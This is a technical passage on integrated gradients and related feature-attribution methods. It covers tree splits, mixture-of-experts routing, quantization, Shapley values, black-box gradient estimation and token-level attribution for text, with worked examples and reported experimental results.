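Suppose the tree's second split is also at 0.5. The path then crosses both splits at once, at the corner (0.5, 0.5), where four regions meet. The output is 0 if neither feature has crossed its split, 2 if only x₁ has, 0 if only x₂ has, and 5 if both have.

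Here GIG uses the Shapley value of the corner. If x₁ crosses first, it adds 2 and x₂ then adds 3. If x₂ crosses first, it adds 0 and x₁ then adds 5. Averaging over the two orders gives 3.5 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂.

A corner where k splits meet has 2ᵏ regions, so the amount of computation grows quickly with k. In Merrill and colleagues' studies, no more than a few crossings in a thousand involved more than one split, but that rate depends on the data. In a table of yes-or-no columns coded as 0 and 1, with every split at 0.5, all the columns that differ between baseline and input cross 0.5 together. Ward and colleagues point out that GIG reproduces the Shapley values when a tree models such all-or-nothing features, but their algorithm leaves out simultaneous crossings, which they suggest estimating by sampling.

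GIG is also unstable because its attributions depend on the order of the crossings. In the original tree, with splits at 0.5 and 0.8, the inputs (0.63, 1) and (0.62, 1) both end in the leaf with output 5. For the first input, x₁ crosses at α = 0.5/0.63 ≈ 0.794, just before x₂ crosses at 0.8, and GIG gives (2, 3). For the second, x₁ crosses at about 0.806, after x₂ has crossed without any effect. The output then jumps from 0 to 5, and GIG gives (5, 0). Two loan applicants with almost identical data and identical scores could therefore receive different reasons for their scores. IG has the same weakness near the ties of a maximum.

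### The uniqueness theorem

Merrill and colleagues claim that GIG is the only method that satisfies a certain set of axioms. Some of these carry over from IG: completeness, symmetry, zero credit for features that the model ignores, and linearity, which means that the attributions for a sum of models are the sums of their attributions. Four others are new:

- Strong symmetry: if two models differ only in that two features have traded places, the attributions trade places too. This applies only where the model is continuous along the path.
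- Insensitivity to remote change: the attributions depend only on how the model behaves close to the path.
- Insensitivity to constant variables: a feature with the same value in the baseline and the input gets zero.
- Reflexivity: swapping the baseline and the input reverses the sign of every attribution.

Merrill and colleagues use insensitivity to remote change to treat each crossing separately. They then use linearity and symmetry to derive the Shapley weights at a corner. They need reflexivity for a path that begins or ends exactly on a split.

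The argument has gaps. As printed, the symmetry axiom requires equal attributions for two features whenever swapping them leaves the model unchanged, whatever values they have. This contradicts the other axioms, which force attributions of 1 and 3 for F = x₁ + x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The symmetry axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues avoids the contradiction because it covers only features with equal values. But with that restriction, the proof for corners needs a further step, because it applies symmetry to features that change by different amounts. The theorem also relies on the uniqueness of IG for smooth models, a claim that Lundstrom and colleagues could restore for deep networks only by adding an axiom.

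Three of the five authors later played down the claim. Ward and colleagues write that uniqueness results of this kind generally depend on slight variations in the axioms, and that they are irrelevant for most applications.

Even with these gaps filled, the theorem covers only splits perpendicular to an axis, such as "x₁ above 0.5", so it applies to ordinary decision trees but not to trees that split on a combination of features. For a slanted boundary, Merrill and colleagues suggest dividing the jump according to the direction perpendicular to the boundary. For example, if the model jumps where x₁ + 3x₂ exceeds 2, then on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), x₁ gets a quarter of the jump and x₂ gets three quarters. They do not prove that this is the only acceptable division, and they have no rule for corners between slanted boundaries.

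### Experiments with GIG

In the first of the paper's three experiments, Merrill and colleagues trained boosted trees to tell apart two interlocking crescents of points. They trained each model on 14,000 of the 20,000 points, using 25 trees of depth 6. They also gave each point a third feature, which was pure noise in the first version, an equal mixture of noise and the correct answer in the second, and the correct answer itself in the third. GIG gave this feature none of the credit in the first version, some in the second and all in the third. This is a sensible check, but an easy one to pass.

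The second experiment used points from two overlapping ovals and a model of 50 trees. GIG's attributions clustered near −0.5 for the lower oval, 0 for the overlap and 0.5 for the upper oval. TreeExplainer, a method that computes Shapley values for trees, separated the groups less clearly. The paper presents this as an advantage of GIG, but it does not show that correct attributions must fall into three groups.

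The third is closest to the intended use. They trained a forest of 100 randomized trees and a neural network to predict forest cover from terrain data, and combined the two in several ways. The attributions in each list are scaled so that the largest has a size of 1. For the trees, elevation had the largest attribution, followed by one wilderness area at −0.478. For the network, the distance to fire points had the largest, at −1, followed by a soil type at 0.246. When a second neural network combined the two rescaled models, the distance to roads came first and the distance to fire points second, at 0.636.

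GIG can evidently process such a mixture, but no experiment tests whether the attributions are right, for example by changing the top features and measuring the effect. The lists are also inconsistent. Elevation is missing from the network's fifteen largest attributions in one table but has a value of 0.755 in another. Averaging signed values in one table and absolute values in the other could explain this, but the paper doesn't mention it.

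Ward and colleagues also tested stability by training a forest on 600 points in two clusters along a diagonal. For 20 points on the diagonal, both GIG and the Shapley value gave the two features about equal credit. They then retrained the forest with extra points scattered over the whole square. With 200 extra points, the Shapley value gave the first feature up to six times as much credit as the second, while GIG changed far less because its straight path stays near the diagonal. This is an advantage if one distrusts the model where it has little data, but it also means that GIG's attributions barely reflected a real change in the forest's behaviour away from the diagonal. Ward and colleagues do not conclude that either method is better.

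### Replacing the jump with a steep slope

A simpler repair is to smooth each jump and apply ordinary IG. For a step from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, one could use

F(x) = sigmoid(10000(x − 0.5))

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With baseline 0 and input 1, the exact integral is 1 to many decimal places. In practice one has to estimate it with a sum, and nearly all of the rise takes place within 0.001 of x = 0.5. The slope reaches 2,500 there and is practically zero elsewhere. These are the results of the usual sum with equally spaced steps:

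| Steps | Estimate (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 50 |
| 51 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.50 |
| 1,001 | 0.13 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 |

With 50 steps, one point lands exactly on 0.5 and contributes 2,500/50 = 50. With 51 steps, the nearest points are 0.01 away and contribute nothing. Captum's default method, Gauss-Legendre quadrature, is no more reliable, giving about 0 with 50 points and 76 with 51. The completeness check would catch all of these errors, but thousands of gradient calculations are a lot of computation for a jump that GIG measures directly from the values on either side.

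A gentler slope is easier to integrate but changes the model. If we replace both steps in the original tree with sigmoids of steepness 10, the output at (1, 1) is 4.6 instead of 5. The attributions are about 2.3 for each feature, whereas GIG gives 2 and 3. These attributions are correct for the smoothed model, but the original tree made the prediction.

Smoothing has a deeper problem at corners, and taking more steps can't solve it. Merrill and colleagues warn that different sequences of smooth functions can approach the same jump but yield different attributions. Suppose a model outputs 1 if both features exceed 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Smoothing the model as sigmoid(β(x₁ − 0.5)) times sigmoid(β(x₂ − 0.5)) gives each feature an attribution of ½. If we replace the second factor with sigmoid(β(x₂ − 0.5) − 5), the product still approaches the same model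 as β grows, but x₁ gets about 0.03 and x₂ about 0.97.

### Expert routing in neural networks

Some neural networks also contain jumps. Many large language models use mixture-of-experts layers, which contain small networks called experts. In top-k routing, a router scores the experts for each token (a word or piece of a word), runs only the k with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs with weights that depend on the scores. *ReMoE* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2024) illustrates the jump with two experts and k = 1. If the weights move from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the router's output moves from (0.51, 0) to (0, 0.51), so a tiny change in the weights replaces one expert with the other.

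To see the effect on IG, let one input x go from 0 to 1. Expert A always outputs 2 and has weight 1 − x, and expert B always outputs 10 and has weight x. The layer runs only the expert with the larger weight and multiplies that expert's output by its weight. The layer's output is therefore 2(1 − x) until x = 0.5, falling from 2 to 1. It then jumps to 5 and follows 10x up to 10. The total change is 8, and the jump accounts for 4 of it.

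At each step of the path, automatic differentiation follows the operations that the layer carried out and treats the choice of expert as fixed. At x = 0.4 the layer ran expert A, so the software differentiates 2(1 − x) and returns −2. At x = 0.6 it differentiates 10x and returns 10. Both derivatives are correct. Their average over the path is 4, so IG attributes 4 to x and misses the jump.

One can instead force the layer to use expert B, the choice at the real input, along the whole path. IG is then 10, which is complete for a layer that always uses B. But that layer outputs 0 at the baseline, while the real layer outputs 2, so the attribution is 2 more than the real change of 8.

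*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) compared the two settings on OLMoE-1B-7B, a language model with mixture-of-experts layers. Nguyen had the model answer 60 factual questions and applied IG to the score of each generated token, interpolating from zeros to the vectors that represent the tokens. The table shows the median completeness gap as a share of the change in the score.

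| Steps | Router chooses afresh at each step | Choices fixed as at the real input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

With 20 steps and fresh choices, the gap was 56%, so it did not shrink steadily as the number of steps increased. Fixing the choices reduced the gap for all 60 questions at 50 steps and for 57 of them at 200 steps. Smaller trials on Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral showed the same broad pattern.

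The remaining 17% probably has other causes. Nguyen ran OLMoE in a 16-bit number format, which rounds heavily. Also, 200 steps may be too few for a path that starts at zero, where normalization layers can be very steep. When Nguyen tested Steerling-8B, a different type of model with no routing on the path, the gap was still 18% after 256 steps.

The attributions were still somewhat useful. Removing tokens in order of attribution lowered the score faster than removing them in random order for 91% of the generated tokens, and adding them back in order of attribution beat random order for 78%. Random order is an easy baseline to beat. However, the size of the completeness gap correlated only weakly with success on these tests (−0.26 and −0.22), so a user who rejects every attribution with a large gap may discard some useful rankings.

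Xu and colleagues provide more precise evidence, though they studied changes inside the network rather than attributions to its input. In Qwen3.6 and Gemma4, which run eight experts per layer, they replaced one of the chosen experts with another in each of two or three layers. They then predicted the change in the model's preference between two answers, using first and second derivatives at five points between the original and replaced outputs. The table gives the mean error over 24 questions, in the units of the model's scores.

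| Model | Later layers choose experts freely | Later choices fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 0.0553 | 0.0002 |
| Gemma4 | 0.1215 | 0.0014 |

With the later choices fixed, the replacements still had more than 90% of their average effect, so the errors did not vanish merely because there was less to predict. With free routing, going from five points to twenty on a subset of the cases lowered the error only from 0.05692 to 0.05691 for Qwen3.6 and from 0.115 to 0.113 for Gemma4, as the formula with the jumps predicts.

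Xu and colleagues also estimate the missing effect from the recorded outputs of the experts, including those the router did not choose. Across three sets of questions, this reduced the error by 60 to 63% on Qwen3.6 and by 22 to 47% on Gemma4. But measuring the effects directly is currently faster than predicting them. For 32 replacements on Qwen3.6, the method took 67 seconds to prepare and 44 seconds to calculate derivatives, while running the altered model 32 times took 2.3 seconds.

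GIG does not directly solve the routing problem, because its theorem excludes boundaries that are slanted or curved in input space, as a router's are. Wang and colleagues instead remove the jumps from the model itself. Their router applies ReLU to each expert's score and uses the result as that expert's weight. The weight shrinks to zero before the expert switches off, so the output has only kinks and IG is complete again. They call this "fully differentiable", ignoring the kinks. In a comparison of small models, the ReLU router averaged 40.0% over seven language tasks, against 39.7% for top-k routing. The method requires training a new model, so it can't help explain an existing one.

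### Rounding and argmax

Quantized networks save memory and time by storing numbers at a limited set of levels. If the software rounds only the weights, it can do so in advance, which leaves an ordinary network with slightly different weights, and IG works as before. Often the software also rounds the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, so these change in steps as the input changes. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) describes the gradient of rounding as "either zero or undefined everywhere". PyTorch's quantized networks do not provide gradients, according to *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023).

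People who train such networks use the straight-through estimator, which rounds as usual when computing the output but sets the derivative of rounding to 1, as if the function were y = x. IG can use these substitute gradients too. If F(x) rounds x to the nearest whole number and x goes from 0 to 2.4, the output rises by 2. IG gives 0 with the true gradient and 2.4 with the substitute, which is much closer. The substitute works less well for a function that does not stay close to y = x. If the function has a single step from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and x goes from 0 to 3, the substitute gives an attribution of 3 for a change of 1.

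*Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) stresses that the estimator does not give the gradient of the function and that there is more than one way to choose the substitute. Different choices can produce different attributions for the same model, so implementation invariance no longer holds. *Automated Numerical Stability Analysis of Deep Learning Operators* (2026) likewise calls the estimator a "biased surrogate". None of these works applies IG, and measurements of the completeness gap in quantized models are hard to find, if any have been published.

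Strictly speaking, every network run on a computer is a step function, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic also rounds each result. Automatic differentiation ignores this rounding and differentiates the exact formula, much as the straight-through estimator does. The steps are usually too small to matter with 32-bit numbers, but they are much larger with 4-bit activations, which have only 16 levels.

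Argmax, which classifiers use to turn scores into a label, is another hard operation. It returns the position of the largest score. The label is constant until a different score becomes the largest, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. The usual remedy is to explain a score, or the margin between the winning score and the next highest, instead of the label. If the scores are 2x and 1 and x goes from 0 to 1, the label switches at x = 0.5 and IG for the label is 0. The margin 2x − 1 rises steadily from −1 to 1, and IG correctly attributes the whole increase of 2 to x.

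*RouterInterp* (2026) uses the same idea for expert routing. It defines an expert's margin as its score minus the k-th largest score among the other experts, so the router runs the expert when the margin is positive. The margin changes continuously with the router's input, so its gradient can show which internal features favoured the expert. The method takes this gradient at a single point and does not integrate along a path. IG could be applied to the margin to add the path, but if earlier layers also route, the margin jumps as the model's original input changes. The margin also explains only why the router chose an expert, not how that choice changed the model's answer.

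## Models without usable gradients

A model can lack usable gradients for two unrelated reasons. One is that the gradients are uninformative. A decision tree's gradient is zero wherever it exists, and attribution for a tree therefore requires a different definition. The other is that the user cannot compute the gradients, even though they are informative, as with a smooth network behind a web interface. IG is well defined for such a network, and the user only has to estimate it by querying the model on inputs of their choice.

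### Baseline Shapley values

The usual substitute for a tree is the Shapley value, which requires only outputs. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, define a version called baseline Shapley, which uses the same input and baseline as IG. For any set S of features, let v(S) be the model's output when the features in S have their actual values and all others have their baseline values. The attribution to feature i among n features is

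φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The last bracket is the effect of switching feature i after the features in S. The factor in front is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The tree from the section on jumps outputs 0 when x₁ is at most 0.5. When x₁ is above 0.5, it outputs 5 if x₂ is above 0.8 and 2 otherwise. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), baseline Shapley uses only four outputs: F(0, 0) = 0, F(1, 0) = 2, F(0, 1) = 0 and F(1, 1) = 5.

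| Order of switching | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 2 | 3 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Generalized Integrated Gradients (GIG) gave (2, 3) for the same prediction. The GIG and Baseline Shapley attributions both add up to 5, but they differ on which feature contributed more. GIG raises both features together and records what happens at each split. Baseline Shapley gives equal weight to the order in which x₂ goes first, where x₂ has no effect and x₁ gets all the credit.

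The same disagreement occurs in continuous models. In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3), IG gives (1, 0) and the Shapley value is (½, ½). IG attributes the whole output to x₁ because x₁ limited the output while both features grew in proportion. The Shapley value measures what each feature adds when it is switched fully on, averaged over all orders of switching the features on. Replacing IG with Shapley values because the gradients are missing therefore also changes what the attributions measure.

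(Sundararajan and Najmi use the same function with input (5, 1) and print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5. By their own definition the values are ½ and ½, since the output stays at 0 until both features have switched.)

They also identify *demand monotonicity* as the axiom that separates the two methods. It requires that raising a feature never lowers its attribution if the output never falls when that feature rises. Baseline Shapley satisfies this axiom, but IG can violate it. If x₁ rises from 1 to 4 in the min example, x₂ becomes the smaller feature, so IG's attribution to x₁ falls from 1 to 0, while the Shapley value of x₁ rises from ½ to 1½. Both methods satisfy linearity and symmetry, give nothing to features that the model ignores, and do not depend on the units of measurement.

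IG instead satisfies *proportionality*. If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature's attribution is proportional to its value. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), IG gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, whereas baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi claim that each method is the only one to satisfy its list of axioms. They assume bounded derivatives, so their argument as it stands does not cover trees, although the baseline Shapley formula still works for trees.

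### From Shapley values to IG in small steps

Sundararajan and Najmi also relate the two methods. They divide the change in each feature into m equal steps, treat every step as a separate feature, compute the Shapley values, and add up the values for each original feature. With m = 1, this is baseline Shapley. As m grows, the paths given by the random orders stay closer to the straight path, and for a smooth function the result approaches IG. The table shows the credit x₁ receives in the cube example and in the tree.

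| Steps per feature | (x₁ + x₂)³ | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 175 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 179 | 2.21 |
| Limit | 180 | 2 |

The tree is not smooth, and its attribution approaches the GIG attribution as the steps become smaller and more numerous. The two features then rise almost together, so x₁ nearly always passes 0.5 before x₂ passes 0.8.

The choice between the methods therefore depends partly on whether a feature can change gradually. A yes-or-no column has no intermediate values, so it is natural to switch it in one step, while a gradual change makes more sense for income. Baseline Shapley also runs the model on mixtures of the input and the baseline, which may be unrealistic. For a loan applicant, it might combine an age of 20 with the baseline's 25 years of credit history. For images, it mixes black pixels with pixels from the photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues speculate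 that such inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data, could distort the attributions.

### Sampling and TreeSHAP

Computing exact baseline Shapley values for n features requires 2ⁿ model outputs, which is about a million for 20 features and infeasible for 1,000. The general solution is to average over a random sample of feature orders. Each order takes about n queries, so an image with 10,000 pixels needs about 10,000 queries per order, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues needed 20 to 300 gradient calculations for IG. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

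The completeness check doesn't help choose the number of orders, because the changes within any single order add up exactly to the total change in the output, so the check always succeeds. In the tree, one sampled order gives either (2, 3) or (5, 0), and both add up to 5. A better check is to repeat the calculation with new random orders and compare the results.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, a faster way to compute exact Shapley values for trees. The algorithm descends each tree once, tracking the proportion of all feature subsets that would end up in each leaf. A leaf below six splits depends on at most six features, so the algorithm never has to list the subsets of all the others. Because Shapley values are linear, it can then add up the results for the individual trees.

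According to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), TreeSHAP's worst-case running time grows as TLD² for T trees with L leaves and depth D, while the direct method's grows as TLM2ᴹ for M features. For 100 trees with 64 leaves, depth 6 and 20 features, these expressions come to 230,400 and about 134 billion. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces this further to linear time. But TreeSHAP has to read the splits and leaves, so it can't explain a tree available only through a web interface or a mixture of trees and neural networks.

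TreeSHAP also comes in two versions, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls interventional and path-dependent. The interventional version takes the values of absent features from a reference dataset. If that dataset is the single row (0, 0), this version gives (3.5, 1.5) for our tree, the same as baseline Shapley. The path-dependent version has no baseline. When it reaches a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and averages their outputs, weighted by the share of the training data that went down each branch.

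Suppose each split divided the training data that reached it in half. The tree's expected output is then 1.75 if neither feature is known, 3.5 if only x₁ is known, 2.5 if only x₂ is known, and 5 if both are known. The attributions are 2.125 for x₁ and 1.125 for x₂. They add up to 3.25, which is the prediction of 5 minus the average of 1.75. These are correct Shapley values, but they compare the input with the training data, whereas the attributions (3.5, 1.5) compare it with the point (0, 0).

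### How to define an absent feature

Merrill and colleagues object that a model does not have a unique set of Shapley values. The Shapley formula requires an output for every subset of the features, but a model gives outputs only for complete inputs. Someone therefore has to extend the model to subsets, and different extensions, which Merrill and colleagues call "lifts", give different Shapley values. By contrast, they argue, the integral that defines IG is unique once the model and the two inputs are fixed.

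The method used to fill in an absent feature can greatly affect the attributions. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common methods: drawing the feature's value at random, from cases that match the known features, or from a causal model of the data. Sundararajan and Najmi show that drawing from matching cases can give credit to a feature the model does not use. Their example model outputs y² and does not use x. In nearly all the data x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, but in one rare case both are 5. Because knowing that x is 5 reveals that y is also 5, x receives half the credit for that prediction, 11.25 out of 22.5.

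In the diabetes example, a linear model ignored seven of the ten features, but this method still gave them nonzero attributions. From such attributions, an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model uses a protected characteristic such as sex. Baseline Shapley gave all seven features zero attribution.

The objection is fair against anyone who reports "the" Shapley values of a model without saying how absent features were filled in. It is much weaker against baseline Shapley, because once the baseline is fixed, its values are as unique as IG's. IG also depends on the baseline, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that the common all-zeros baseline can give counterintuitive results because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. In our tree, changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (0.6, 0) changes both the GIG and the baseline Shapley attributions to (0,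 3).

IG's attributions also depend on the choice of path. If we credit each jump to the feature that is moving, a path that raises x₁ all the way and then x₂ gives (2, 3) for the tree, and the opposite order gives (5, 0). Baseline Shapley averages over such paths, which change one feature at a time, whereas IG and GIG use the diagonal.

### Estimating the gradients from queries

If the model is smooth but its gradients are unavailable, the user can still apply IG by estimating them. Recording the output at 50 points along the path does not separate the features' contributions, because all the features change together and each difference between successive outputs combines their effects. These differences add up to F(x) − F(x′), which takes only two queries to compute.

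To split the total, one has to move each feature separately at every point p of the path:

∂F(p)/∂xᵢ ≈ [F(p with xᵢ increased by h) − F(p)] / h

This requires one query at the point and one more for every feature. For 1,000 features and 50 steps, that is 1,001 queries per step and 50,050 in total.

| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| IG with automatic differentiation | 50 gradient calculations |
| IG with separate differences | 50 × 1,001 = 50,050 queries |
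| Baseline Shapley, one random order | about 1,000 queries |
| Baseline Shapley, 50 random orders | about 50,000 queries |

At ten queries a second, 50,050 queries take 83 minutes. The increase h also can't be too small. If the slope is 0.1 and h is 0.001, the output changes by only 0.0001, which is invisible if the interface rounds scores to three decimals.

For a tree, a tiny h is useless because the difference is almost always zero. But if h is as large as the distance to the next point on the path, the differences capture the jumps. With ten steps from (0, 0) to (1, 1), raising x₁ from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 2, raising x₂ from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 3, and all the other differences are zero. This gives GIG's (2, 3) without using the split locations. With only two steps, both features cross their splits in the same step and the method gives (2, 0), an error that the completeness check catches in this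 case.

Random perturbations can reduce the number of queries. Cai and Wunder (2023), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, propose a method called GEEX. For each query, it picks a random point on the path, adds random noise to every feature at once, and multiplies the resulting score by the noise. If high scores tend to occur when a pixel's noise is positive, the average of these products is positive for that pixel. With normally distributed noise ε of standard deviation σ, the attribution is

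GEEXᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of [F(x′ + α(x − x′) + ε) × εᵢ / σ²]

Each query provides some information about every feature, so the number of queries need not grow in proportion to the number of features. But the estimate gets noisier as the number of features grows, so large inputs still need more queries for the same precision.

Cai and Wunder used 5,000 queries per explanation. Their colour photographs have 268,203 values each, so the separate-difference method would need more than 50 times as many queries for a single point on the path. They tested the attributions by replacing pixels with baseline values, from the highest attribution to the lowest, and measuring the average proportional drop in the model's score. A larger drop means the method ranked the influential pixels higher.

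| Method | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | ImageNet (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, true gradients | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.881 |
| GEEX | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.795 |
| RISE, random masks | 0.910 | 0.893 | 0.766 |
| LIME | 0.865 | 0.817 | 0.693 |
| Estimated gradient at the input only | 0.883 | 0.838 | 0.381 |
| Random order | 0.309 | 0.357 | 0.400 |

GEEX beat the other query-only methods on all three datasets. It scored slightly above IG on the small images and clearly below it on the photographs, where its score approached IG's as the number of queries increased. On the photographs, the estimated gradient without a path did worse than ranking the pixels at random, so the path mattered even when the gradients were approximate. But the test depends only on the ranking of the pixels, so it does not show that GEEX's attribution values match IG's.

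GEEX's attributions generally do not add up exactly to F(x) − F(x′), because the average in the formula gives the gradient of a blurred model, whose output at each point is the average of F over the noise. Cai and Wunder state that the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′) with enough queries, but strictly they add up to the difference for the blurred model. For example, if F steps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, the input goes from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.3, the attribution approaches 0.90 instead of 1 as the number of queries grows. However, the blurring is also what allows GEEX to give sensible answers for models with jumps.

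Sometimes the analyst can't run the model on new inputs and has only a table of past inputs and outputs. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) proposes IGCS, a variant of IG for this situation. IGCS averages the recorded outputs, weighting each case by its similarity to the one being explained, and differentiates the weights instead of the model. The inputs can be of any type for which the model returns a number. The attributions describe how the average output varies among similar recorded cases, which may differ from how the model would respond if one feature changed.

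### Differentiable surrogates

One can also train a smooth network, called a *surrogate*, to imitate the original model and then apply IG to the surrogate. LIME also uses a surrogate, but a simple linear one fitted around a single input. The resulting attributions describe the surrogate, which can match the original model's predictions perfectly and still give the wrong explanation of how that model works.

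Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but x₂ equals x₁ in all the available data. A surrogate that computes (x₁ + x₂)/2 matches the model on all of that data. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), IG gives (½, ½) for the surrogate, whereas the correct attribution for the original is (1, 0). The completeness check passes because the two models agree at both ends of the path, and they also agree everywhere between. Querying both models at (1, 0) reveals the difference, since the original outputs 1 and the surrogate outputs ½.

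Anyone who uses a surrogate for IG should therefore train and test it on inputs where features vary separately, especially near the path. This also requires querying the original model, but one surrogate can produce many explanations, whereas GEEX needs new queries for each input.

### What Google's tools recommend

Google Cloud recommends IG in Vertex Explainable AI for differentiable models such as neural networks, especially those with many features. For non-differentiable models, such as ensembles of trees and neural networks, it recommends sampled Shapley, which uses random feature orders. Sampled Shapley also works for differentiable models, but Google Cloud says it uses more computation than necessary. Google deprecated Vertex Explainable AI on March 16, 2026, and plans to shut it down on March 16, 2027, according to Google Cloud's deprecation schedule.

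BigQuery ML, which trains models inside Google's database service, uses different attribution methods for different model types. Google Cloud's *BigQuery Explainable AI overview* lists TreeSHAP for boosted trees and random forests, IG for neural networks, and sampled Shapley for automatically built AutoML models. If a user registers the same boosted trees in Google's Agent Platform, the method changes to sampled Shapley. The same prediction could therefore get different attributions in the two products, either from sampling error or because the two methods treat absent features differently.

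These recommendations sensibly match the method to the access each model allows. But both guides describe IG as having "the same axiomatic properties as the Shapley value", which hides the difference between demand monotonicity and proportionality. A user who follows the table might assume IG scores from a neural network and Shapley scores from a forest measure the same thing.

### An impossibility theorem for both methods

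People who use IG or SHAP, a family of Shapley-based methods, often want to know what would happen if a feature changed. For example, a rejected loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would help. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, neither IG nor SHAP can reliably answer such questions.

The basic problem already appears with one feature, baseline 0 and input 1. Compare these two models:

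- Model A outputs x.
- Model B outputs 3x up to x = 0.5, and 2 − x from there on.

Models A and B both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every method that satisfies completeness gives x an attribution of 1 in both. But raising x slightly above 1 increases the output of model A and lowers that of model B. A positive attribution therefore does not mean that a higher value would increase the output.

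The theorem extends this to models with many features. It covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, and that the class of possible models includes certain piecewise linear functions, as the class of moderately sized ReLU networks does.

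In the proof, Bilodeau and colleagues give the feature any attribution they like by keeping the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changing it farther away. Suppose a rule uses the feature's attribution to decide whether the model is rising or falling near the input. If the rule detects at least 80% of falling models in the worst case, it also misclassifies at least 80% of rising models in the worst case. A rule that ignored the attribution could do equally well.

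This is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often attributions mislead in practice. It also does not show that they divide the difference from the baseline incorrectly. In their experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether attributions predicted the effect of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and IG were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients at noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

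The theorem doesn't rule out methods that answer a more specific question. The gradient at the input shows how a model responds to sufficiently small changes, and it is 1 for model A and −1 for model B. For larger changes, one can run the model on changed inputs and look at the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many random queries are needed to detect whether a model responds to a feature at all, if its output can change no faster than its input. By their formula, five queries give a 92% chance of detecting a response of 0.01 within a range of 0.05 for one feature. For ten features that may vary together, a chance above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries, because the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. These tests need no gradients, so they work equally well through a web interface.

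## Applying the method to text through embeddings

Interpolating between token identifiers is not useful because their numbering is arbitrary. The midpoint between identifiers 1000 and 2000 is 1500, which belongs to some unrelated word. In an example from the documentation of PyHealth, a software library for models of patient records, the point a quarter of the way from identifier 0 (padding) to identifier 245 (type 2 diabetes) is 61.25, and the model has no entry with that number.

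The standard solution is to interpolate between embeddings instead of token identifiers. A language model first replaces each identifier with its embedding from a table, a vector of hundreds or thousands of real numbers learned in training. All later operations work on real numbers, so one can interpolate between two embeddings and differentiate the output with respect to them. This makes the calculation possible, but it doesn't guarantee that the model behaves sensibly at points that don't correspond to any token.

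### Token scores

IG now gives one attribution per embedding dimension. A text of 20 tokens with 768 dimensions each gets 15,360 numbers, and a single dimension rarely means anything to a reader. The usual remedy is to add up the attributions of each token's dimensions. If e is a token's embedding and b is the baseline vector at the same position, the token's score is

score = Σ_d (e_d − b_d) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂e_d dα

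where the sum runs over the dimensions d. All the tokens move along the path together, and by completeness their scores add up to the change in the output.

Suppose a text has two tokens with embeddings a = (1, 2) and b = (3, 1), the model computes F = a₁b₁ + a₂, and the baseline is all zeros. On the path, a is (α, 2α) and b is (3α, α). The derivative with respect to a₁ is b₁, which rises from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5. The other rows of the table are calculated the same way.

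| Dimension | Change | Average derivative | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| a₂ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| b₁ | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| b₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first token scores 3.5 and the second 1.5. They add up to 5, which is the model's output of 1 × 3 + 2.

If a word spans several tokens, their scores can also be added together. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that splits "unmotivated" into three tokens, and the word's score is the sum of the three token scores.

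One could also summarize each token by the norm of its attributions, the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example, the norms are 2.5 for the first token and 1.5 for the second, which add up to 4 and so break completeness. A norm is also never negative, so it doesn't show whether a word raises or lowers the output. A token with attributions of 3 and −3 has no net effect, but its norm is 4.2.

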